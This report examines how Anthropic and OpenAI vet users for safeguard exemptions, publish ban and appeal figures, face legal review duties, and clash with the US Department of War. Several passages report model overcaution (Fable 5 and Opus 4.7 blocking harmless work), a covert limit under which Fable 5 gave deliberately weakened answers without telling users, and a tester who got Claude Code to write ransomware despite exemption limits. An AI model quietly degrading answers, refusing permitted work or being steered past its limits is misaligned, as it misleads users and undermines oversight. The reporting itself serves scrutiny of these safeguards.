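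Each tier's effect also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Red makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but the more advanced GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI can therefore trust a customer with one model but not with a more dangerous one.

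OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which an established company will find easier to argue than a newcomer. Individuals go through an identity check by the verification company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device.

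OpenAI states that a purchase or commercial agreement alone can't guarantee access, though its account managers may help an approved customer with the setup. This rule keeps the decision away from people who gain from the sale, in line with delegation theory.

Even after approval, reduced refusals are off by default. An organisation's owner or administrator first enables them for particular users or projects. The user then turns on a switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or the developer adds a setting to the request. OpenAI doesn't state a reason for these steps. One likely purpose is to prevent a company from accidentally exposing a looser model to the public, which might happen if approval changed every request automatically. OpenAI forbids customers to extend Daybreak to their own clients or users. The switch gives little protection if someone steals an approved account, because the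 thief can turn it on.

It also creates a new kind of false alarm. A tester who forgets the switch sees the same refusal as someone without approval, and may report a classifier error when using the switch would have fixed the problem. OpenAI therefore tells users to check their model and settings before contacting Support. Users can report a clearly defensive request that still fails, but OpenAI doesn't say who can lift the block or how soon.

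OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of its application page, gives the programme's terms in English. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts. It must also cover third-party claims if someone uses those accounts in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. An administrator therefore has a strong reason to refuse access to a colleague who doesn't need it. In Holmström's terms, this brings the agent's preferences closer to OpenAI's.

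### Recovering a locked account

A criminal who can't pass vetting may try to steal the account of someone who has passed. Individuals with Daybreak access must therefore turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to sign in, including at least one hardware key. OpenAI can withdraw approval if the user turns this protection off or no longer has a qualifying key registered.

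If she loses a key, she can use another registered one. If she has lost every way to sign in, she needs a recovery key she saved earlier. After entering it, she must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery. OpenAI presumably wants to give the real owner time to notice if a thief is using the recovery key.

Support agents can explain these options but can't shorten the process. They can't restore ordinary access by resetting the password, removing the extra protection, or adding or deleting sign-in methods. An impostor therefore can't get into an account by persuading an agent, and the calls that Clorox describes would have failed under these rules. But a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get her account back, even if she can prove who she is.

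Starting a recovery doesn't remove a user's Daybreak access. But if she loses approval because of her security setup, she has to repair the setup, verify her identity again and reapply for the exemption. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will approve her again.

These rules protect individuals, while organisations go through a separate process. Advanced Account Security isn't available for accounts that a company manages centrally. If the company's help desk can reset those logins, a caller may be able to deceive it instead. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its higher tiers, which reduces this risk, but only if the help desk doesn't replace lost keys too readily.

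### Biology

Both companies vet biologists in a similar way, but they give individuals fewer ways to get access. In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking by hand whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work, according to a notice in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life sciences research.

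OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for select institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. It admits there that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier for vetted organisations that use its mainstream models. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's line for the most advanced biology, is separate.

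A laboratory's biosafety controls matter because they limit what a dishonest or careless employee could do with an answer. An independent scientist may be just as honest but has no institution to supervise her. As in the earlier worked example, the risk of one catastrophic mistake justifies some extra caution.

### Exceptions for governments

Government customers can get a change in the policy itself, which vetting doesn't offer. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting covert influence campaigns. The bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force.

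Under its current Usage Policy, Anthropic itself judges whether a government contract's limits and the applicable safeguards adequately mitigate the harm. A written exception doesn't necessarily change what a classifier blocks, so an analyst with permission to study a sabotage campaign could still have her request blocked.

OpenAI's terms for its cyber programme limit government users to defensive work for an approved government mission or approved infrastructure. They may not use the access for offensive operations, and contractors may not use it for their general corporate security. These terms cover only that programme, so they don't rule out broader exceptions in other contracts.

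### Changing a safeguard for everyone

The exemptions described so far apply only to some users, but in August 2026 Anthropic changed a classifier for everyone. It had released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones, because it thought the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what content is allowed or blocked. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. In tests, biology questions fell back to a less capable model about 85 percent less often. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited without having to prove who they were. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

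Overrides could not have achieved this. If the old classifier wrongly stopped 100,000 questions a week, and all the remaining fallbacks were also mistakes, the change would prevent 85,000 wrong blocks a week. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 7,000 hours to clear one week's blocks. But a mistake in the new rules would also affect every user. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gives no figure alongside the 85 percent for how many harmful requests get through.

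It also doesn't name the person or team that approved the change. The companies' broader safety frameworks assign the largest decisions to senior executives. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate could accept or reject it, and a board committee oversaw the process. Those rules mainly covered whether the company could release a model with its safeguards as a whole. Adjusting one classifier is a smaller decision, and the engineers who do it may have considerable authority in practice, even when an executive has to sign off.

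### Vetting in place of judgement

The two cyber programmes are similar enough to compare directly:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Individuals for the lowest tier, administrators for organisations | Individuals for Blue, administrators for organisations |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | OpenAI |
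| Evidence | Identity and security controls, plus proof of testing work for higher tiers | Identity, account security, capabilities and intended work |
| Scope | One organisation and tier; client work needs separate approval | Approved accounts and projects, once somebody enables it |
| What stays blocked | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and other listed harms | Unauthorised or malicious work; some model refusals also remain |
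| Monitoring | Retained data and human review of safety flags, with some exemptions | Safety checks on requests; data retention follows the customer's settings |
| How access ends | Anthropic withdraws it after violations | OpenAI's discretion, or a lapse in account security |
| Who hears an appeal | Nobody named for refusals, which applicants can answer by reapplying | Nobody named for refusals; Support can't change them |

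Both companies have moved most human judgement to before a request arrives. A reviewer decides whether an organisation is trustworthy, and software applies that decision to thousands of later requests. Bovens and Zouridis would call this arrangement largely system-level, with the reviewer's judgement as the one remaining street-level decision.

This makes persuasion harder. An impostor can't get an answer in five minutes by claiming that a hospital is under attack, because everyone waits for the review. On the evidence from Twitter and Clorox, this is an improvement over letting a support agent decide during a call.

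A standing exemption is worth more to an attacker than a single answer, so he will spend more to get it. Suppose a forgery has a 10 percent chance of working. If one answer is worth $1,000 to him, he will pay up to $100 for the forgery. If an exemption is worth $50,000, he will pay up to $5,000, which might buy an old company with a clean registration. The evidence required for an exemption must therefore be much harder to fake than the evidence for lifting one block. Anthropic's higher tiers seem designed with this in mind, but its lowest tier depends heavily on the identity check.

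Repeated applications are another weakness. If each decision takes two days and a refused applicant must wait seven days to reapply, someone could apply for Defense Access about 40 times a year. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be about 55 percent. Real attempts shouldn't be independent, because the company can link them to the same verified identity. Anthropic doesn't say whether reviewers see an applicant's earlier refusals, but reviewers should see them.

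Some secrecy about these programmes is sensible. OpenAI's silence about its verification checks, for example, gives forgers less information to exploit. The same argument doesn't justify secrecy about who makes the decisions. A forger would learn little from knowing whether the US government has a veto, who can grant Red access as an exception, or whether a second employee reviews a disputed ban. Customers could use those facts to judge how fair the process is.

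Vetting also favours established firms. An annual report, an accreditation and a year-old bug bounty are reasonable evidence that a firm is real, but weaker evidence that each of its testers is honest. A large firm may therefore pass even if it has a corrupt employee, though background checks reduce that risk. A talented newcomer who works alone may fail. To make this less likely, an AI company could let newcomers work under the supervision of an approved firm until they have their own record.

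The hardest case is someone with an urgent need and no approval. A company in Hugging Face's position could apply for Defense Access, which covers incident response, but even a two-day review is slow during a break-in. Neither company's rules describe a faster route for emergencies. Security teams can avoid the problem by applying in advance, since the lowest tier doesn't require much. A small hospital without a security team probably won't think to do this. During an attack, its best option may be to hire an incident-response firm that already has approval for client work, if it can find and afford one that day.

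## Enforcement figures and reported errors at AI companies

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and appeals that succeeded. These totals leave out blocked requests, so the penetration tester wouldn't be counted unless Anthropic banned her account.

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported about twice as many for the second half. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the previous six months.

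| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate (successful appeals / appeals) | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals / bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The overturn rate more than tripled in 2026, and Anthropic doesn't say why. Its detection may have become less precise as bans rose almost eightfold, which would be a reason to fix the detection. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, which might be a reason to check the reviewers. Or people with better cases may have started to appeal.

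### Why the overturn rate isn't an error rate

About 96% or 97% of the users Anthropic banned in the latest period didn't appeal, and nobody knows how many of those bans were mistakes. The total number of mistaken bans would be 42,000 if Anthropic reversed all of them on appeal, and about 1.2 million if the users who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did. Both figures assume that reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

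The totals also mix different kinds of ban. Anthropic tells banned users that the reason may be repeated misuse, a breach of the terms of service, or an account created in a country it doesn't serve. If 10 million of the 11.4 million bans were for location and none of those users won an appeal, Anthropic would have reversed 3 percent of the remaining bans, compared with 0.37 percent of all bans. The mix may also have changed over time. Anthropic described enforcement of its Usage Policy alone in its first update, but also mentioned its terms of service and its policy on supported regions in the later two.

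Anthropic also judges its own work. A reviewer who applies the same mistaken criterion as the classifier will uphold the ban, and the error will not appear in the figures. A company could reduce its overturn rate to zero by refusing every appeal.

Pending appeals also lower the reversal rate. Anthropic has warned banned users that replies are taking longer than normal. If, for example, 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still pending at the end of June, reviewers would have reversed about 14 percent of the appeals they had decided.

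An average of 2,200 people appealed each day during the half-year. Reviewing their appeals would take about 35 full-time staff at five minutes each, or more than 400 at an hour each. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on appeals, so outsiders can't tell whether an appeal gets a real investigation or a quick look.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI and Google publish fewer comparable figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

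Companies also file reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. Anthropic puts the counts in a separate spreadsheet and warns that the EU's standard templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI classes some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions for one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension count can't be read as the number of people locked out. Google's report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its AI model Gemini.

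Online platforms as a whole reverse a far larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in the EU in two years. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts that at about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users contested. Many of those decisions concerned a single post or its visibility rather than whether an account's history showed misuse. Anthropic's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes or because it admits fewer of them.

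### Complaints about blocked work

Public evidence about blocked requests consists mostly of complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises reporting by The Register that users posted more than 30 complaints about Claude Code on the code-hosting site GitHub in April 2026. Users said Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model had refused ordinary programming tasks, structural biology work, prompts in Russian and material from a cybersecurity course.

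Thirty complaints don't give an error rate, because the number of requests is unknown and most people who hit a block probably don't report it. No one has independently checked that all the blocked requests were harmless. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replying on Cursor's behalf told one user that there were "a lot of false positives on legit code". This is better evidence than one user's complaint because Cursor passes on requests from many customers, although Cursor had a reason to blame its supplier.

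Some users complained that the safeguard did not apply their approved exemptions when they used the model through the API. If they were right, the software failed to carry out an override that a reviewer had granted.

Helton ran into both kinds of error within days. After the wrong block in April, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work but said the approval didn't cover things like writing ransomware. Helton then got Claude Code to write ransomware. This is one person's account. Ransomware that stays on a tester's own machine harms nobody, but an attacker who had passed the same vetting might have got the same help.

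### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests to help develop cutting-edge language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would still respond to such requests, but with deliberately weakened answers and without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its published safety document. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

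On a service that handled 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000 weakened answers. The estimate doesn't include how many of the affected requests would be harmless. Users couldn't have helped to find out, because people don't appeal decisions they don't know about. For the same reason, the overturn rate for an invisible safeguard could be zero even if it were wrong half the time.

Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to the less capable Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner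 with very few false positives.

Users who can see each block can reword a request until it passes, so the classifier has to cover more variations, including some harmless ones. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. But a visible mistake harms an honest researcher less than a hidden one, because she can complain or switch models instead of relying on an answer the company has deliberately made worse. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

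Fable 5's visible safeguards also blocked harmless work. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that the company had expected this at first but wanted to release the model as soon as it could. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic therefore accepted some wrong blocks to release the model earlier, and it made that choice for every user.

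### A failed check that support couldn't explain

Mistakes can also happen when someone applies for an exemption. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check for OpenAI's cyber programme, then getting a message that the company couldn't verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. The researcher tried four or five more times, as the page instructed, with the same result. OpenAI's support replied that it couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

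The researcher suspected that an earlier application for the organisation version of the programme had triggered a bug. A colleague on the same team had succeeded after trying several devices. OpenAI moved the discussion to a private support ticket without confirming or denying a fault, so the thread doesn't show whether there was one or how many people it affected.

Support agents could send a suspected fault to an engineer even without the power to lift a refusal. The engineer would fix the software without deciding whether to trust the applicant. According to the researcher, the agents at first said they had no way to report a fault to engineers.

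### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI described the case in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then decided whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name.

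Other accounts suggest that staff disagreed. Fortune (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that victims' families and others suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

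The plaintiffs also allege that the overruling decision came from the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played a part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, but in the remarks Bond quotes he didn't say who made the final decision.

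People at OpenAI considered a referral, but the company didn't make one. Who made the final decision is disputed. If the plaintiffs are right, specialists recognised the danger and somebody with less expertise overrode them. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a threshold that was too high, and giving them more authority might not have changed the outcome. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account under the new ones. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer.

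More evidence may come out soon. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge has ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs could show what information the reviewers had, but probably not who made the decision. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and that the company is challenging that order in court.

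The outcome alone can't show whether the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it. If reviewers saw 10,000 equally worrying accounts a year and ten of those users went on to attack someone, referring them all to the police would include 9,990 people who would have hurt nobody. If there were only 100 such accounts, referring them all would be much easier to defend. OpenAI hasn't said how many there were.

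### The missing figures

Neither company's transparency page gives the three figures that would be most useful for deciding who should hold override authority. One is the false-positive rate of each safeguard. Anthropic could estimate this rate for bans by having people outside its Safeguards team investigate a random sample of 1,000 misuse bans, including those nobody appealed. If they found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 4 and 6.5 percent. Separate rates matter because Anthropic can run several classifiers on the same conversation. If ten classifiers each wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, and their errors were independent, about 1 percent of harmless conversations would trigger at least one classifier.

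If a company assigns cases at random, the number of reversals by each reviewer would show whether a few lenient reviewers account for most of the successful appeals. The company could publish these numbers without naming the reviewers.

The last is misuse after a reversal. Anthropic restored about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, and it could count how many it later banned again. A person would need to check those repeat bans, because an honest user who returns to the same work may trigger the same faulty classifier. The count would also miss attackers who weren't caught the second time. Still, if investigators confirmed misuse on 20 of the restored accounts, Anthropic would have little reason to stop its reviewers from reversing bans, unless one of the 20 had done something catastrophic. If investigators confirmed misuse on 10,000, Anthropic would need to give its reviewers better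 evidence or less authority.

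## What the law requires, and what governments have claimed

AI companies designed most of their appeal procedures themselves and can change them at any time. European law limits that freedom by giving some people the right to have a human review an automated decision. Whether the penetration tester could use this right depends on where she lives, who owns the account, and whether the company blocked one request or banned her.

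### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for its contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

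One blocked request probably doesn't affect the tester enough to qualify, since she can reword it or use another model, but a ban might, especially if she works alone and depends on the tool. In a similar case in 2023, drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the closures as automated decisions because Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

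The right belongs to individuals, so a security firm that loses its account can't invoke it. Because the United States has no general federal equivalent, an American tester must rely mostly on the company's own terms.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "confirm". In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two organisations, but the same reasoning might apply to a reviewer who approves nearly every ban a classifier proposes. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear how often a reviewer must disagree with the classifier before the decision counts as the reviewer's own.

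In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities called for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. An OpenAI support agent who can't reverse a failed identity check wouldn't meet that standard. OpenAI could reply that losing access to looser safeguards isn't a significant effect, and a court would have to decide.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health information people often type into a chat, still face tighter limits. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful"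 involvement, so a reviewer who approves everything unread shouldn't count under the Act either.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an override. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration, and an AI company's misuse classifier isn't on it. The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

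### Reviewers with no real power

A company can nominally comply with a human review rule by appointing a reviewer who can't do the job. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes the assumptions that make this mistake easy, though it doesn't interpret the law.

One is that operators have the authority to decide. They may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Britain's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

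Another is that operators have the tools to override. Screens may give them too little information or respond too slowly. In the Polish job centres where clerks almost never changed a profile, some local managers had discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the EDPS.

The EDPS also rejects the idea that human oversight can make up for a defective system. An organisation that expects staff to catch errors may test less before launch and put off repairs. An AI company could make the same mistake by pointing to its appeals form whenever someone complains about a faulty classifier.

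The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are a useful test of who should hold an override. By Clorox's account, its help-desk agent had the power to intervene but never gathered the information. A salesperson may know a lot about a customer but earn a commission that depends on the decision. A specialist who can phone the hospital could meet all four conditions, provided her manager doesn't punish her for lifting blocks.

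### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more specific. Article 20 requires online platforms to offer users a free way to complain about certain decisions, including suspensions. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Article 21 lets users take the same disputes to a certified outside body.

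Both articles apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and make it public. A private conversation with an AI model doesn't clearly fit that definition. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, its catalogue of custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Of these, the custom GPTs and the forum fit the definition best, because users publish material there. OpenAI states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which ones. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, the company said that a human agent reviews appeals against terminated accounts.

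The reason for a ban can also affect whether a user has a right to appeal. X's *Digital Services Act* help page describes the right as covering decisions that a user's information is illegal or breaks the terms. Someone Anthropic bans for creating an account in an unsupported country may therefore have no claim under these articles, while someone it bans for the content of a public post would have one.

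On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category whose threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million such users in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic says its own services are well below the threshold.

The designation doesn't seem to give a banned user any new right to complain. As *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out, the DSA does not place search engines in any of its three service categories, and Articles 20 and 21 cover only platforms. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Tech Policy Press. Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), think it is still unsettled how far the new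 duties apply to the chat function.

When those duties start in January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks to the public and accept independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data about those risks. If regulators treat wrongful blocks as a risk to users' rights, researchers could request the false-positive rates that OpenAI doesn't publish. This wouldn't help an individual tester, but it could show whether thousands of people like her have the same problem.

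| Law | A blocked request | An account ban | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside | Possibly, for an individual | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably outside | Possibly, for an individual | The same, plus notice of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Outside | Outside | Nothing directly, since the duty concerns design |
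| DSA, Article 20 | Probably outside | Yes for published content, unclear for private chats | A complaint that a machine alone can't decide |
| DSA, Article 21 | Probably outside | As for Article 20 | A non-binding outside decision |

These laws mostly give the tester a right to have someone consider her complaint, but none entitles anyone to a favorable decision. Except under Article 21, the reviewer can work for the company that banned her.

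### What outside bodies have found

Article 21 has created the closest thing to an independent panel for account bans, though the published evidence is about social media platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Centre accepts disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not about any AI service. It asks the platform for the disputed material and checks the decision against the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights.

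The Centre overturned 1,714 of the 2,907 decisions in which it could review the material, or 59 percent. In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the material, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88 percent, but default rulings don't show whether the platform had been right.

The overturn rate is much lower for suspended accounts, the disputes closest to an AI company's bans. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the material in fewer than 150 of the cases it decided. It overturned 35 percent of those. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's own, which is well below it, because the Centre's users chose to go to an outside body and the platforms in effect chose which cases it could examine.

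*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that another body, User Rights, found platforms' decisions unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1 percent of cases with a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo, who wrote the paper with colleagues, work for User Rights. Platforms pay for these proceedings and users generally don't, so a body that often sides with users may attract more work. That is a reason to have someone else check a sample of its decisions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

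Platforms must also engage in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them. According to User Rights, TikTok handled the material in line with the body's decisions about 90 percent of the time, and Meta's platforms did so about 13 percent of the time. An outside body's power therefore depends heavily on the company it reviews.

This model would need some changes to work for misuse bans. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is too slow for a tester in the middle of a job. An AI company might also have good reason not to send outsiders a conversation about making a pathogen more dangerous. If the appeals body then ruled for the user by default, and the ruling were binding, a malicious user could win because the evidence was too dangerous to share. A body with binding powers would need reviewers with the right clearance and a secure place to read the evidence.

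### The Department of War and two limits on Claude

Governments have claimed authority over safeguards in three ways. They have asked companies to remove limits on government use, made companies restrict what everyone can use, and helped vet private users, as the US government does for Anthropic's highest cyber tier. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, is an example of the first.

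Most of the undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

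No automated safeguard enforced those two limits. The special version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The Department wanted Anthropic to give up its right to object. It didn't need an override to get an answer from the model, because the limits were contractual promises.

In 2025, safeguards in the commercial version of Claude blocked some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its suppliers to adapt the agency's access, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. That problem was much easier to solve because both sides wanted the work to go ahead.

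At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. He said that otherwise the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

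The Department's main argument was about who commands the armed forces. Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Department. A commander has good reason to want a tool whose supplier can't object during an operation, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. In court, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's hostile statements in the press meant the Department couldn't trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three appeal judges seemed receptive at a hearing in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

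Anthropic replied that it accepted the Department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

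The two sides therefore disagree about who should decide when the law doesn't address a use. If Congress hasn't considered AI surveillance, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the department that wants to conduct it. Under Anthropic's clause, an unelected company decides, although the clause binds only customers who sign it.

The Department relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The judge noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. The judge presumably also noticed that Hegseth had been inconsistent in threatening to declare the company both a danger to national security and essential to it.

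On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk that the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government.

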